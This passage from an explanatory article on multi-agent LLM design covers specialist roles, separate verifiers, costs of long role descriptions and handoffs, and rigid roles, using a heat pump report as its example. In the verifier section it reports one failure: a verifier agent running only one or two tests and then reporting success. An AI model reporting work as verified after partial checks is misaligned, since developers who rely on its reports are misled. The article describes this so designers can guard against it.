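Anthropic sees a use for specialist agents when a single agent would have too many tools, often 20 or more, or conflicting instructions. For example, a customer support agent should be patient, while a code reviewer should be critical. Giving these jobs to separate agents is a standard remedy for inter-role conflict.

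Checking is the main case where dividing agents by job title can work. Phillips reports that a separate verifier consistently works well, because it needs only the finished product, the requirements and a way to test it. The most serious failure occurs when a verifier runs one or two tests and reports success, so Anthropic recommends explicitly instructing it to run the full set. TeamBench's results with verifiers show that even a clear duty to check everything may not be enough.

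Letting an agent write the tests for its own code is also risky. Suppose the programmer in the expenses team wrongly assumes that dates put the month before the day. It will probably make the same mistake in its tests, and a verifier that only runs those tests will approve the program. The verifier has to get the requirements from the user's request, not from the programmer.

If the heat pump report covered three countries, a developer could assign a different agent to each country to choose the sources, settle conflicting figures and draft that part. A separate checker would still compare the citations with the sources. No agent would have to explain its figures to a writer, but the team would need to make someone responsible for keeping the scope consistent across countries. Otherwise one draft might count office buildings and another might leave them out.

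A report short enough for one agent to research and write may need only that agent and a checker. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to start with a single agent and add others only for a specific reason.

### The costs of specifying too much

The new heat pump roles are about four times as long as the originals but come to only about a hundred words. A large team can have far more role text. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the main agent uses the subagents' descriptions to decide when to delegate. The software displays a warning when custom descriptions exceed 15,000 tokens in total, as fifty descriptions of just over 300 tokens each would.

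Anthropic recommends keeping subagent descriptions short and putting the details in each subagent's own system prompt, which loads only when that subagent runs. This saves space but may leave the main agent without information about where the subagent's duties end. A boundary between two agents should appear in both agents' instructions, even if the details appear in only one.

More rules also create more chances for contradiction. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict, and forty rules form 780. Most pairs will be harmless, but a developer is unlikely to check them all.

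Adding roles increases the number of handoffs between agents. OpenAI warns that splitting an agent too early creates more prompts, traces and approvals without necessarily improving the result. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that the receiving agent sees the entire conversation unless the developer filters it. If a conversation is 20,000 tokens long at the first handoff, and each of three specialists adds 5,000, the specialists start with 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000 tokens to read. A filter shortens the input but could remove a fact that the next agent needs.

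There is less evidence on rigidity. CrewAI warns against roles so narrow that an agent can't handle variations in its work, but reports no test of this. The closest example is Yang and colleagues' strict message format, which kept some runs from finishing.

The heat pump specification has a similar weakness. The writer can use only figures from the researcher's table, so it has to ask for a missing number even when it already has the source open. The developer could let the writer add the number itself, provided it marks the number for the researcher to confirm. The researcher would still be responsible for the figures, and the writer wouldn't have to stop and ask for each missing one.
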